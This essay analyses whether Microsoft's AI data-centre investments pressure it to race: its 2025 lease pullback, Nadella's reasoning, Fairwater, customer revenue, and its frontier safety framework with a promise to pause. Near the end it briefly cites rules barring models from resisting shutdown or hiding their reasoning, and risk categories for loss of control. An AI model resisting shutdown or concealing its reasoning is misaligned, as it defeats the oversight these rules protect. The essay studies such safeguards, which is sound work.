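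On February 21, 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had canceled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two landlords. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they need. For comparison, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates that the main building of a Fairwater data center uses about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors.

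TD Cowen also found that Microsoft was abandoning deals before they became leases. Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* that the company had let agreements for more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) on larger sites expire and had walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each.

On March 26 the same analysts put the total much higher, writing that Microsoft had abandoned pending leases for 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over six months. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* added that Microsoft had canceled or deferred some existing leases in the previous month. A week later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) reported that Microsoft had halted talks or delayed work in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois,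 North Dakota and Wisconsin.

In April Microsoft confirmed that it was halting a $1 billion project in Licking County, Ohio, and would keep two of the three sites as farmland. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, wrote that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects" (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*). Microsoft later stopped work again on two expansion sites at Mount Pleasant. It gave no reason this time, although a person familiar with the project told CBS 58 that such pauses were normal (*Microsoft halts construction on portions of the $3.3B Mount Pleasant campus*).

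Microsoft didn't deny any of this. It answered TD Cowen's February and March notes with the same statement, word for word, as DCD (2025) noticed. In it, Microsoft said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its plans in some areas but would keep growing in all regions and still spend about $80 billion that fiscal year. The annual spending total alone would therefore not have shown the pause. On the day of its April 2025 earnings call, Microsoft also promised to expand its European capacity by 40 percent within two years, CIO Dive (2025) reported.

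### What Microsoft had actually signed

TD Cowen relied on channel checks, which means asking companies in the supply chain what a customer is doing. This is a good way to learn that a deal has ended, but suppliers don't see Microsoft's forecasts, so they can't reliably explain why. The analysts admitted in February that they had less detail than they wanted about the reasons and stressed that their explanation was only an interpretation.

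SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers building by building, had separately told its clients about the exits in December 2024. It agreed that Microsoft was pulling back but thought the press had misunderstood how. In *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) objected that the widely reported 2 gigawatts consisted of non-binding letters of intent. The next table combines the two firms' findings.

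| Type of commitment | Rough size | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| Signed leases due to start between 2025 and 2028 | 5 GW | Kept them |
| Other signed leases | 0.2 GW by February, plus an unknown amount in March | Canceled or deferred them |
| Letters of intent and pending leases | 2 GW or more | Let them lapse |
| Its own construction, planned for 2025 and 2026 | 1.5 GW | Froze it |

By February, Microsoft had dropped signed leases equal to about 4 percent of those it kept. The episode therefore shows that Microsoft can decline to sign leases, but it is much weaker evidence that the company can get out of them after signing.

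Even those few cancellations may have depended on landlords missing deadlines. According to DCD (2025), TD Cowen suggested that Microsoft was using late buildings and late power to justify the cancellations, and compared this to Meta's 2022 exit from leases linked to its virtual-reality plans. If so, the leases probably let a tenant leave when the landlord misses a deadline. A company that wanted to leave for safety reasons could do the same, but only for buildings that were late.

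Microsoft's freeze on its own construction, which it couldn't blame on a landlord, is more impressive. According to Patel and colleagues, these projects already had power and permits, but Microsoft stopped putting up the buildings and delayed or canceled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

### Why Microsoft pulled back

TD Cowen attributed most of the drop in new leasing to Microsoft's decision not to support more training work for OpenAI, and this explanation has the best support. SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft took more than 60 percent of all newly leased capacity from early 2023 to mid-2024, and much of that was for OpenAI. In January 2025 the two companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI could get computing power elsewhere. Ford, Lim and colleagues, in *Microsoft pulls back on data centers from Chicago to Jakarta*, report that Michael Intrator, who runs the neocloud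 CoreWeave, called the pullback "pretty localized" and pointed to the changed relationship with OpenAI. Intrator had reason to play down the pullback, since Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer and investors were worried about demand, but Nadella later gave much the same explanation.

The analysts also believed that Microsoft had more data centers on the way than its forecasts required. Hood had said in January that the company was short of power and space, but she was describing a shortage at the time, and most of the abandoned leases were for later years. TD Cowen also thought that some of the excess was in places that didn't suit ordinary cloud customers. The oversupply was probably a result of the decision about OpenAI rather than a separate cause of the cancellations, since a company that plans buildings for one huge customer and then turns down that customer's business will have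 too many.

Delays in power and construction seem to explain which leases Microsoft canceled better than why it stopped signing new ones. According to TheFly's summary of a TD Cowen note, the cancellations were tied to these delays, and Microsoft was still looking for more space near its existing cloud data centers, so it had not entirely lost interest in building.

Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, called the February reports "business as usual" for a company that spends $80 billion a year, and correctly pointed out that Microsoft had never officially signed many of the leases. Nadella similarly told investors on the April 2025 call that Microsoft had been adjusting its building and leasing for 10 or 15 years. But Klein was commenting on a few hundred megawatts, before the March note and before SemiAnalysis described a complete freeze on new leasing. Such a freeze is hard to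 call ordinary for a company that had recently done more than half of the market's leasing.

Microsoft's new leasing had stopped by the second half of 2024, months before January 2025, when investors also began to worry about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just shown it could build a strong model cheaply. DeepSeek therefore can't have caused the pullback.

The OpenAI explanation counts against the view that data centers force their owner to race. In June 2024 Microsoft had leased more future capacity than the next four hyperscalers combined, according to Patel and colleagues. OpenAI wanted to use such capacity to train more advanced models as quickly as possible, and Microsoft turned down much of that work. Craig Ellis of B. Riley Securities told O'Brien that OpenAI was moving toward ever more advanced systems and that Microsoft "may not have been moving that same direction."

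But the pullback did little to slow the race. Oracle took over much of OpenAI's work. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reported that, according to TD Cowen's checks, Google picked up some of the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the United States. TD Cowen had already judged in February that the overall effect on demand for leased data centers was neutral. If Microsoft stopped for safety reasons and its rivals did not, those rivals would probably take over its sites in the same way.

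### What Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel

Nadella explained his thinking in two long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The first, *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, came out in February 2025, in the same week as TD Cowen's first note. The two discussed whether AI could raise the world's economic growth to 10 percent a year. Patel asked why, if it could, Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion.

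Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that a company can "go off the rails completely" if it thinks only about supply. He used Microsoft's revenue from running AI models as a check on how much to build. When Patel mentioned railways built ahead of demand, Nadella replied that their investors had lost a lot of money.

He also predicted that "there will be overbuild." Companies and governments were all rushing to build, he said, so prices would fall, and he was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. On this plan, Microsoft would let others build too much and then rent from them cheaply. Microsoft did lease a lot, but it signed most of those leases during a shortage, so it may not have got the low prices he expected.

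In the second interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, joined Dwarkesh Patel. Dylan Patel said that before the pause his firm had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, and that it now expected about nine and a half. He asked why Microsoft had stopped.

Nadella's main reason was that he didn't want Microsoft to become "a hoster for one company." He argued that a customer as large as OpenAI would eventually build its own data centers, leaving Microsoft with capacity designed for a customer it no longer had. He also didn't want to be stuck with a single generation of processors. Nvidia's newer chips need so much more power and cooling per rack that a building designed for one generation may not suit the next, and Microsoft would be depreciating the old chips over four or five years.

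Dylan Patel objected that Microsoft could have built the extra 3.5 gigawatts and used them for Copilot or its other customers. Nadella replied that he might want that capacity in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, since European rules, for example, can prevent Microsoft from serving European customers from Texas. He also preferred to spread construction over 2027 and 2028. He insisted that Microsoft still wanted to build, but different things in different places and at a different pace.

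These are sensible commercial reasons, and they fit what TD Cowen and SemiAnalysis had found. But Nadella made an exception for the computing power that Microsoft's researchers use. He said Microsoft should treat it as a research expense and suggested it might grow tenfold in 16 months or two years. Only the rest, he said, should follow demand. The exception matters for racing because it limited his caution to the machines that serve customers and left out those Microsoft uses to develop new models.

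Nadella did talk about safety in the February interview, saying that nobody could deploy AI systems that were "out of control" because society wouldn't accept it and the courts would hold somebody responsible. He wanted Microsoft to set aside computing power for alignment research and to keep AI agents inside restricted software environments. But he was talking about how to release AI, and he didn't present any of this as a reason to build fewer data centers. He also didn't mention safety when he explained the pause in November.

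### The shortage that followed

Microsoft's forecasts soon turned out to be too low. Hood kept postponing the date by which she expected the company to have enough capacity.

| Earnings call | When Hood hoped to have enough capacity |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | By June 2025 |
| April 2025 | Some time after June 2025 |
| July 2025 | By December 2025 |
| October 2025 | After June 2026 |

"I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she told analysts in October 2025. A year later demand still exceeded supply.

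Microsoft's spending plans changed just as quickly. In April 2025 Hood expected capital expenditure to grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, and she repeated this in July. On the October call, about six months after the first forecast, Microsoft (2025) said that spending would grow faster instead. The company planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80 percent within the fiscal year.

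New data centers take years to build, so Microsoft also rented from neoclouds. In the weeks before the November interview, it announced deals with IREN, Nebius and Lambda, and it was also renting from Oracle. Nadella told Dylan Patel that he was happy to lease buildings or even rent processors by the hour where Microsoft could already see the demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called renting from neoclouds the worst of Microsoft's options, because the neocloud takes part of the profit. Suppose customers pay $10 for computing that costs $6 to supply. Microsoft would keep $4 if it used its own machines, but only $2 if it paid a neocloud $8.

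Fortune reported that by March 2026 Microsoft was picking up a Texas data center project that OpenAI didn't want. Crews were preparing more ground by July 2026 at Mount Pleasant, where the pauses had begun, according to Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* (2026).

### Whether the pause was a costly mistake

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think it was. They calculate that Oracle signed more than $420 billion of contracts with OpenAI in twelve months, which should bring it about $150 billion of gross profit. Over five years that is $30 billion a year, or about 15 percent of the $194 billion of gross profit that Microsoft made in fiscal 2025. (They put it at more than 18 percent, which doesn't follow from their own figures.)

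This estimate of what the pause cost is probably too high. Oracle will earn the money only if OpenAI can pay, and OpenAI's commitments are many times its revenue. Microsoft would also have earned a lower return on this business than on its other work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate Oracle's return on the capital it invests in AI at 20 percent, compared with 35 to 40 percent for Microsoft as a whole. They also accept that OpenAI would have come to provide almost half of Azure's revenue, a dangerous dependence on one customer.

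Microsoft lost some of this business for reasons other than caution. Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and had part of the site running by September 2025, while Microsoft's first phase in Wisconsin still wasn't running more than two years after work began. OpenAI might have gone to Oracle even if Microsoft had never paused. It also remained a Microsoft customer, promising in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

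The shortage is a better measure of the damage, but the abandoned leases can't have caused much of the shortage in 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that the drop in leasing would affect capacity only from 2027. On the April 2025 call, Microsoft's Hood likewise told investors that some data center decisions take two to three years to produce results and others five to seven. The frozen construction could have contributed sooner, because Microsoft had planned to open those 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft (2025) said in July that it had added more than 2 gigawatts in the previous twelve months, so at that rate the freeze put off about nine months of growth.

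Hood acknowledged in October 2025 that Azure's revenue "could be higher" if Microsoft had more capacity, but wouldn't say by how much. The construction freeze probably cost Microsoft some revenue, and the neoclouds probably took some of its profit. The leasing freeze may cost it more in 2027 and 2028, if demand holds up. None of this came close to endangering the company, whose Azure revenue grew by 40 percent in the quarter before Hood spoke.

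### What Microsoft may have learned

A company that loses business by being careful may be less careful next time. In July 2025 an analyst asked Hood how Azure's growth would compare with capital expenditure growth in the coming years. She declined to say when the two growth rates would cross, explaining that anyone who picks a date during an expansion will usually be "too conservative." By November, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft was taking almost any capacity it could get soon, including at remote sites.

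Hood also said that for several years Microsoft had been short of space and power, not processors. The obvious lesson is to secure buildings early and buy processors late. This is close to the strategy she described to investors in 2026, and it fits the growth in Microsoft's uncommenced leases, which more than tripled in the year to June 2026. If Microsoft drew this lesson from the shortage, the 2025 pause has made another pause harder, because leases are the spending the company can least easily stop. But demand was growing so fast that Microsoft might have signed the same leases anyway.

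Nadella seems to have learned something different, or at least he shows no regret. On the October 2025 call, an analyst asked whether another company had taken business that rightfully belonged to Microsoft. Nadella said that Microsoft turns down some demand it could serve when the work is too concentrated in one customer, one place or one kind of computing, and that each time he says no, "the day after, I feel better." A chief executive has reason to defend his decisions to investors, so this isn't strong evidence of what he privately believes. Still, he held the same position on bulk buyers a year later, when the shortage had made the cost of refusing them much clearer.

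The episode probably taught Microsoft not to run short of buildings, but left Nadella still willing to hold back by refusing customers he doesn't want.

### Why a commercial pause is only partial evidence

There is no sign that safety was a reason for the pause. In its statements, Microsoft mentioned design changes, customer demand and pacing. TD Cowen, SemiAnalysis and Mizuho disagreed about a good deal, but all looked for commercial or practical causes. Microsoft didn't publish its safety doctrine until November 2025, after the pause was over, so it can't have paused to follow that doctrine.

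The episode counts against the strongest version of the racing argument, that a company that has spent this much can no longer hold back. SemiAnalysis's forecast for Microsoft in 2028 fell by roughly a quarter, and the company gave up its lead in leasing by pulling back. Its shares fell only about 1.3 percent after the March report. This is some evidence that investors won't always punish a company for slowing down, although many investors in early 2025 were worried that Microsoft was spending too much and may have welcomed a pause.

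It is also better evidence than a cut during a slump would be, because OpenAI's demand was real and Microsoft let a competitor meet it. Microsoft's executives can evidently watch a rival sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars without feeling they have to match them.

But Microsoft gave up that revenue because it expected to make more money another way. Nadella wanted a broader set of customers and newer chips, and he thought both would be more profitable over the next 50 years. If Microsoft gave up a dangerous model, it might have no better business to turn to. The pause also took no services away from existing customers, because Microsoft mostly stopped work on empty land, half-finished sites and leases it hadn't signed. Withdrawing a model from Copilot would disrupt customers at once. And Microsoft could end the commercial pause whenever its forecasts improved, as it did within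 months, but nobody could say in advance how long it would take to make an uncontrollable model safe.

The two kinds of pause would look most alike if Microsoft's executives came to see a dangerous model as bad business. Nadella's remarks about the courts suggest that he would if the model was visibly out of control, since Microsoft could face lawsuits and lose the public's trust. He could then refuse to release it for much the same reasons that he refused to build for a single customer. The case is harder if Microsoft's own researchers distrust a model that has not yet harmed anyone and competitors are selling something similar. Going ahead would then make commercial sense, and nothing Microsoft did in 2025 shows whether its executives would hold back anyway.

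## Whether full data centers depend on ever more capable models

The argument that the spending forces Microsoft to race assumes that customers will fill its data centers only if AI models keep improving. The assumption looks most plausible at Fairwater, where Microsoft built whole sites to train larger models.

### How Fairwater differs from an ordinary data center

An ordinary cloud data center runs many small, largely unrelated jobs, such as websites, email and business software. Microsoft designed Fairwater to act as one computer working on one enormous job, according to its *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. In training, each processor works through a slice of the data and shares its results with all the others so they can update the model together. One slow connection can leave hundreds of thousands of processors waiting, as Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology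 officer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

Most of the design is meant to prevent that waiting. Each rack holds 72 Nvidia processors that work as a single unit, and one network joins all the racks. The buildings have two stories to shorten the cables. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts the power of a rack at about 140 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes use on average. Air can't carry away that much heat, so Microsoft pipes liquid through the servers, then chills and reuses it.

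Microsoft also connects the sites with dedicated fiber-optic cable, so the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites can train one model together. Russinovich said more capable AI takes ever larger infrastructure, and training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." OpenAI, Microsoft's superintelligence team and Copilot all use the network.

### What the sites cost and how much is running

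Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The next table draws on its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, both from July 2026. Epoch expresses computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 processors, an older type, that would do the same work.

| | Wisconsin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
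| Buildings running | 1 | 4 |
| Power for servers | 369 MW | 636 MW |
| Computing power, in H100s | 446,000 | 769,000 |
| Cost so far | $14.0 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Projected power in 2028 | 2,263 MW | 636 MW |
| Projected computing power in 2028, in H100s | 4.5 million | 769,000 |
| Projected cost in 2028 | $85.7 billion | $24.1 billion |

The two Fairwater sites together have about a gigawatt of server power. Microsoft added that much capacity in the quarter ending June 2026, so Fairwater is still a small part of the capacity it owns and rents.

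The projected growth of Microsoft's Wisconsin site is the best evidence that the company is building for larger models. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud and AI business, told Patel that Microsoft had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. Epoch projects almost exactly another tenfold increase at the Wisconsin site.

The Mount Pleasant build-out may take longer than Epoch expected. Epoch assumed that a second building would open in February 2027 and nine more by May 2028. But *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft would finish its second data center there in 2028 and now planned seven buildings for the expansion instead of nine. Total floor space for the expansion would increase from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet, and Microsoft said the change would bring capacity online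 sooner. Microsoft can add more buildings, because the village board had approved up to 15 data centers (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*).

When the first Wisconsin facility became fully operational in June, Microsoft (2026) called it "the world's most powerful supercomputer." Epoch AI estimates that the facility has less computing power than the Atlanta site, which it ranks fifth among known AI data centers. Microsoft and Epoch may be measuring different things, since Epoch counts all the processors on a campus whether or not they share a network.

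### Whether a training site can do everyday work

Running a finished model, called inference, needs much less coordination than training. A Fairwater rack has 14 terabytes of shared memory, while a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. A single rack can therefore run such a model for customers without using the other racks. The racks are very well suited to this work, but it leaves the expensive network between them mostly unused.

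Atlanta's power supply also suits training better than inference. To save money and time, Microsoft left out the usual backup power for the AI processors and relies on a grid connection that it expects to work 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes without power a year. After an outage, a training run can restart from its last saved copy, whereas a customer's request fails unless another site takes over. Microsoft has many other sites, so this is only a nuisance for inference.

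Nadella told Patel that Microsoft would use Fairwater for inference and data generation as well as training. He also argued on commercial grounds against specializing too far, since one breakthrough in model design could make a network built for one kind of model useless.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that ratio, hardware accounts for about $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of Wisconsin and Atlanta. If a tenth of that pays for specialized networking that only large training runs need, Microsoft would waste roughly $2.6 billion of equipment by giving up such runs, which is less than 2 percent of its operating income in fiscal 2026. The rest would still be useful for inference if customers wanted that much of it.

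So the design of the buildings creates only a weak financial incentive to build larger models. The people who use the buildings may have a stronger motive, since a research team that has waited two years for a machine ten times as powerful will presumably want to train a model on it.

### How much of the demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of Microsoft's customers depend on better models because building them is their business. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services on top of its earlier contracts, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. OpenAI can now buy from rival clouds too, but its commitments still made up a large part of Microsoft's backlog in June 2026.

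Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure in November 2025. Its current minimum commitment is $44.9 billion, or about $6.8 billion a year until May 2033. This may replace the $30 billion or add to it.

OpenAI greatly increased the backlog. RPO rose from $392 billion at the end of September 2025, just before the $250 billion deal (Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*), to $627 billion by March 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the January earnings call, reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of RPO that month and that the rest had grown by 28 percent in a year.

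For June 2026, Microsoft gave growth rates instead of OpenAI's share. RPO had grown by 84 percent in a year to $678 billion, but by only 25 percent without OpenAI. These rates imply that OpenAI's share was at least 32 percent. The total a year earlier was $368 billion. If none of that was OpenAI's, other customers' contracts grew to 1.25 × $368 billion = $460 billion, which leaves $218 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI already accounted for $50 billion of RPO in June 2025, its share a year later was 41 percent.

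Revenue depends less on the AI laboratories than the backlog does, but the dependence seems to be growing. Since nearly 90 percent of the $214 billion of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from other customers, frontier model companies must have provided a little over $21 billion, or about $5.4 billion a quarter. The analyst's figure for OpenAI alone in the September quarter, 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, comes to about $10.2 billion, nearly twice the earlier average for all the laboratories together. Neither Nadella nor Hood disputed it. If all of it went through Azure, OpenAI provided 31 percent of Azure's revenue. (Some of it may be OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so the true proportion could be lower.)

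The laboratories probably matter even more to the AI business alone. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* reported that Microsoft's AI revenue was running at $37 billion a year in the March 2026 quarter, up 123 percent. If that figure includes sales to the laboratories, they may well have provided at least half of it.

Microsoft warned in its annual report that some of the partners it relies on for AI models are also large Azure customers, and that they may use less of Azure than it expects. It added that overestimating demand could force it to write down the value of its data centers.

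### Signs that better models bring in business

Ordinary customers also respond to new models. On Microsoft's October call, Nadella credited OpenAI's new models with part of the September quarter's growth, and Hood said more generally that high-quality models had helped. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year, after more than doubling in the June quarter.

The unexpected boost was modest. Hood had forecast Azure growth of about 45 percent, and the result was 48 percent. The extra three points are worth roughly $0.7 billion, or 2 percent of Azure's revenue for the quarter. Hood attributed the surprise to engineering improvements as well as higher revenue per token, so better models can explain only part of it. But her forecast presumably already included some growth from new models, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much.

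Nadella's description of customer behavior supports the idea that Microsoft needs regular releases. On the October call, he said that a company may start with a frontier model, move to a cheaper one, and then return to a frontier model for a few months when the next one comes out. Each release therefore brings back some spending that had moved to cheaper models. If the releases stopped, more and more customers would settle on whichever cheap model met their needs.

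That would be a problem for a company that needs to keep its processors busy, because cheaper models use fewer of them. In July Microsoft said that switching to one of its own voice models had cut processor costs in Dynamics, its business software, by 89 percent. Customers would have to use the feature about nine times as much to keep the same processors busy. Businesses that pay less per task may give AI more tasks, but ninefold growth is a lot to expect from a single feature.

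Older models can also move from data centers to personal computers. Nadella told investors in October that with the latest Windows computers "you can run last year's frontier models on your laptop." He meant this as good news for Windows, but for Azure it means that a model that needs a data center today may soon run without one, so Microsoft has to keep offering something that a laptop can't run. This is better evidence that full data centers depend on ever more capable models than anything Hood or Nadella said about the latest models.

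### Signs that today's models would do

However, Microsoft can't currently meet demand for existing models. Hood described the shortage in July as "relatively extreme," and it had not ended by October. The shortage is good evidence that existing models could fill the existing data centers, but much weaker evidence that they could fill twice as many.

Microsoft's efficiency gains come closer to testing whether full data centers depend on better models. When engineers get more work out of the same processors, the company has more to sell without a better model. In the September quarter, it increased the Copilot work its machines could handle by more than 50 percent, and it moved capacity freed by such improvements to Foundry. Hood said in July that Microsoft sells this extra capacity within the same quarter. However, strong new models were on sale at the time, and they may explain some of the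 demand.

Buyers also want models that aren't at the frontier. Foundry's revenue from open-source models, which anyone can download and run, grew tenfold in a year. Nadella said big companies now care more about cost, reliability and security, and that for them "it's not about the next big thing." He has an interest in believing this because Microsoft sells the databases, storage and security tools used with models, but his examples are persuasive. Rolls-Royce, for instance, uses AI agents to manage maintenance and supplies for jet engines with 30,000 parts. A company that has spent a year building such a system is unlikely to switch it off because no better model has appeared.

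Many large customers have only just begun to use what they have bought. Volkswagen announced in October that it would give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. NHS England is giving it to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved participants an average of 43 minutes a day. Rollouts like these could keep demand growing for some time even if the models stayed the same.

The backlog (RPO) supports this view too. It rose by $51 billion between March and June 2026, and Microsoft attributed all of the increase to customers other than frontier model companies. In October 2025, Hood told analysts that customers signing contracts of about two years "intend to use it in relatively short order," according to CRN. This suggests that they weren't mainly buying in anticipation of distant breakthroughs. But a bank that rents Azure to run OpenAI's newest model also counts as a customer other than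 a frontier model company, and its demand may still depend on OpenAI's progress.

### Two years without a better model

The next table divides Microsoft's revenue for the September 2026 quarter, in billions of dollars, by what would probably happen to it if no company released a model more capable than today's for two years. It assumes that the analyst's 11 percent is right and that all of OpenAI's money goes through Azure.

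| Source | Revenue | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the cloud, such as Windows and Xbox | 28.4 | Hardly any |
| Cloud services other than Azure, mainly Office | 30.7 | Continues, but Copilot becomes harder to sell at higher prices |
| Azure, from customers other than OpenAI | 23.0 | Continues, with slower growth and falling prices |
| OpenAI | 10.2 | Inference continues, training shrinks |

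About two thirds of Microsoft's revenue comes from the top two rows and would be fairly safe. OpenAI's spending is the most exposed. If half of it pays for training and research, a standstill would threaten about $5 billion a quarter, or 5.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue. The loss might be smaller, because laboratories could keep training models without releasing them, or use the processors to study how to control their existing models.

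Growth is a harder problem, because Microsoft plans to double its capacity in two years. Azure's annualized revenue in the September quarter was $133 billion, about $41 billion of it from OpenAI. The next table shows what might happen under three sets of assumptions. The 25 percent growth rate is how fast the backlog grew excluding OpenAI, and the 10 percent rate is a deliberately pessimistic guess. In all three, the data centers start full and prices stay the same.

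| Yearly growth from other customers | OpenAI's spending | Azure revenue after two years | Capacity in use if Microsoft doubles it | Capacity in use if Microsoft stops expanding after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unchanged | $185 billion | 70% | 98% |
| 25% | Halved | $164 billion | 62% | 88% |
| 10% | Halved | $132 billion | 50% | 70% |

Even in the most pessimistic case, Azure would earn about as much as it does now, but Microsoft would have built far more than it could fill if it went ahead with its plans. Microsoft could realistically stop expanding after a year, since it commits to most of its equipment about a year ahead, and doing so would avoid much of the excess. It therefore doesn't seem to need better models to keep today's data centers full, though it probably needs them to fill the planned doubling.

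The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Prices would probably fall during a standstill, because open-source developers would catch up with the frontier and customers would move some work to their own computers. But Microsoft would start with a queue of customers it can't yet serve, and Azure's other customers have probably been increasing their spending by more than 25 percent a year.

A standstill would most endanger the contracts with the laboratories, which come to at least $218 billion for OpenAI and $44.9 billion for Anthropic. The laboratories would still owe the money but might be less able to pay it, because both have made commitments that assume rapid growth, and investors might stop funding them if that growth depended on models they couldn't release. But they would also save a great deal on training, so a laboratory with many paying customers might end up with higher profits.

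Microsoft's management said in January 2026 that most of its contracts for AI processors cover the machines' entire useful lives, according to StatementDog. If those customers remain solvent, Microsoft will recover the cost of those processors whether or not anyone releases a better model. Most ordinary customers have much shorter contracts, and many would come up for renewal during the standstill or soon after it. Those customers could then ask for lower prices, but no rival would have a better model to offer them.

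That protection would disappear if Microsoft held back alone. If it refused to host a dangerous new model that Amazon and Google were willing to sell, some of the customers who bring Azure $23 billion a quarter might leave for the better model, even though their current one still worked. Microsoft's need to fill its data centers would make those departures more damaging, but its rivals' decision to sell the model would cause them.

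## Whether the safety doctrine has ever held back a model or a building

According to the racing argument, Microsoft would sell a dangerous model rather than lose customers to a rival, whatever its safety doctrine required. How likely that is depends on what the doctrine requires and whether Microsoft has ever turned down substantial revenue for safety reasons.

### What Microsoft has promised

The doctrine is spread over four texts. Suleyman gave his general view in his November 2025 essay, and Microsoft issued the current version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026. In September the company opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for how MAI models should behave. On November 30 Suleyman told Axios that companies should stop building AI they can't align, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives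 draw a red line* (2026).

The next table compares the four. Its entries for the code follow *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a close reading by a consultant (Hennis, 2026).

| Text | Kind of statement | Does it cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure? | Does it mention spending or computing capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's essay | Opinion, with one general promise | No, it is about what Microsoft AI builds | Only to attract recruits |
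| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Company policy, with a promise to pause | Only if Microsoft retrains them heavily | Only to define which models it covers |
| Code of conduct | Draft policy on how models behave | No | Not in Hennis's account |
| Axios interview | Opinion about what companies should do | Unclear | Not in the published quotations |

The essay contains no rule for stopping. Suleyman asks how anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence is safe and admits that nobody he has met "has a reassuring answer to this question." If "we can't align it" meant "we can't guarantee that it is aligned," Microsoft would have to stop now. He evidently means something weaker, since his team is still building, but he hasn't explained what.

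He does propose one kind of restraint, which is to build systems for particular fields, such as medicine, because he expects them to be easier to contain than a system that can do everything. This could hold Microsoft back from the most dangerous designs, but he gives no test for when a system has become too general. The proposal also fits poorly with his later aim of catching up with the leading general-purpose models.

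The Axios interview goes further than the essay. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's model building, said, "It's very straightforward that we should stop entirely," in remarks quoted by International Business Times. But he said "should," not "will," and an interview doesn't bind Nadella or the board.

The code of conduct is much more detailed. It bans MAI models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). An MAI model must also fail at a task if it could succeed only by seriously violating the code. But these rules for a model's behavior don't settle when Microsoft must stop building one. Hennis points out that the company calls the code a north star, not a guarantee of how its models perform today.

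The code also can't have held back any model so far, because Microsoft isn't yet using it in training. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft plans a revised version toward the end of 2026.

### The promise to pause

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the only one of the four with a procedure for stopping. It applies to models subject to the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. Microsoft first runs general tests of reasoning, coding and autonomy on such a model. It runs them during and after pre-training, after the later stages of training, before release, and then at least every six months. If the model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft tests it for specific dangers and rates each one low, medium, high or critical.

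| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps an expert make a new weapon, or a person with some scientific training make a known one | Helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Helps a person of modest skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Helps an unskilled person exploit major weaknesses, or an expert defeat strong defenses |
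| Autonomy | Does several days of general human work alone, or nearly all coding as well as an expert | Automates all of AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |
| Loss of control | No threshold yet | No threshold yet |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold yet | No threshold yet |

Microsoft can release a model only after safeguards have brought every rating down to low or medium. It promises that if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it will "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. It repeated the promise in its report to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which AI companies publicly describe their safety practices.

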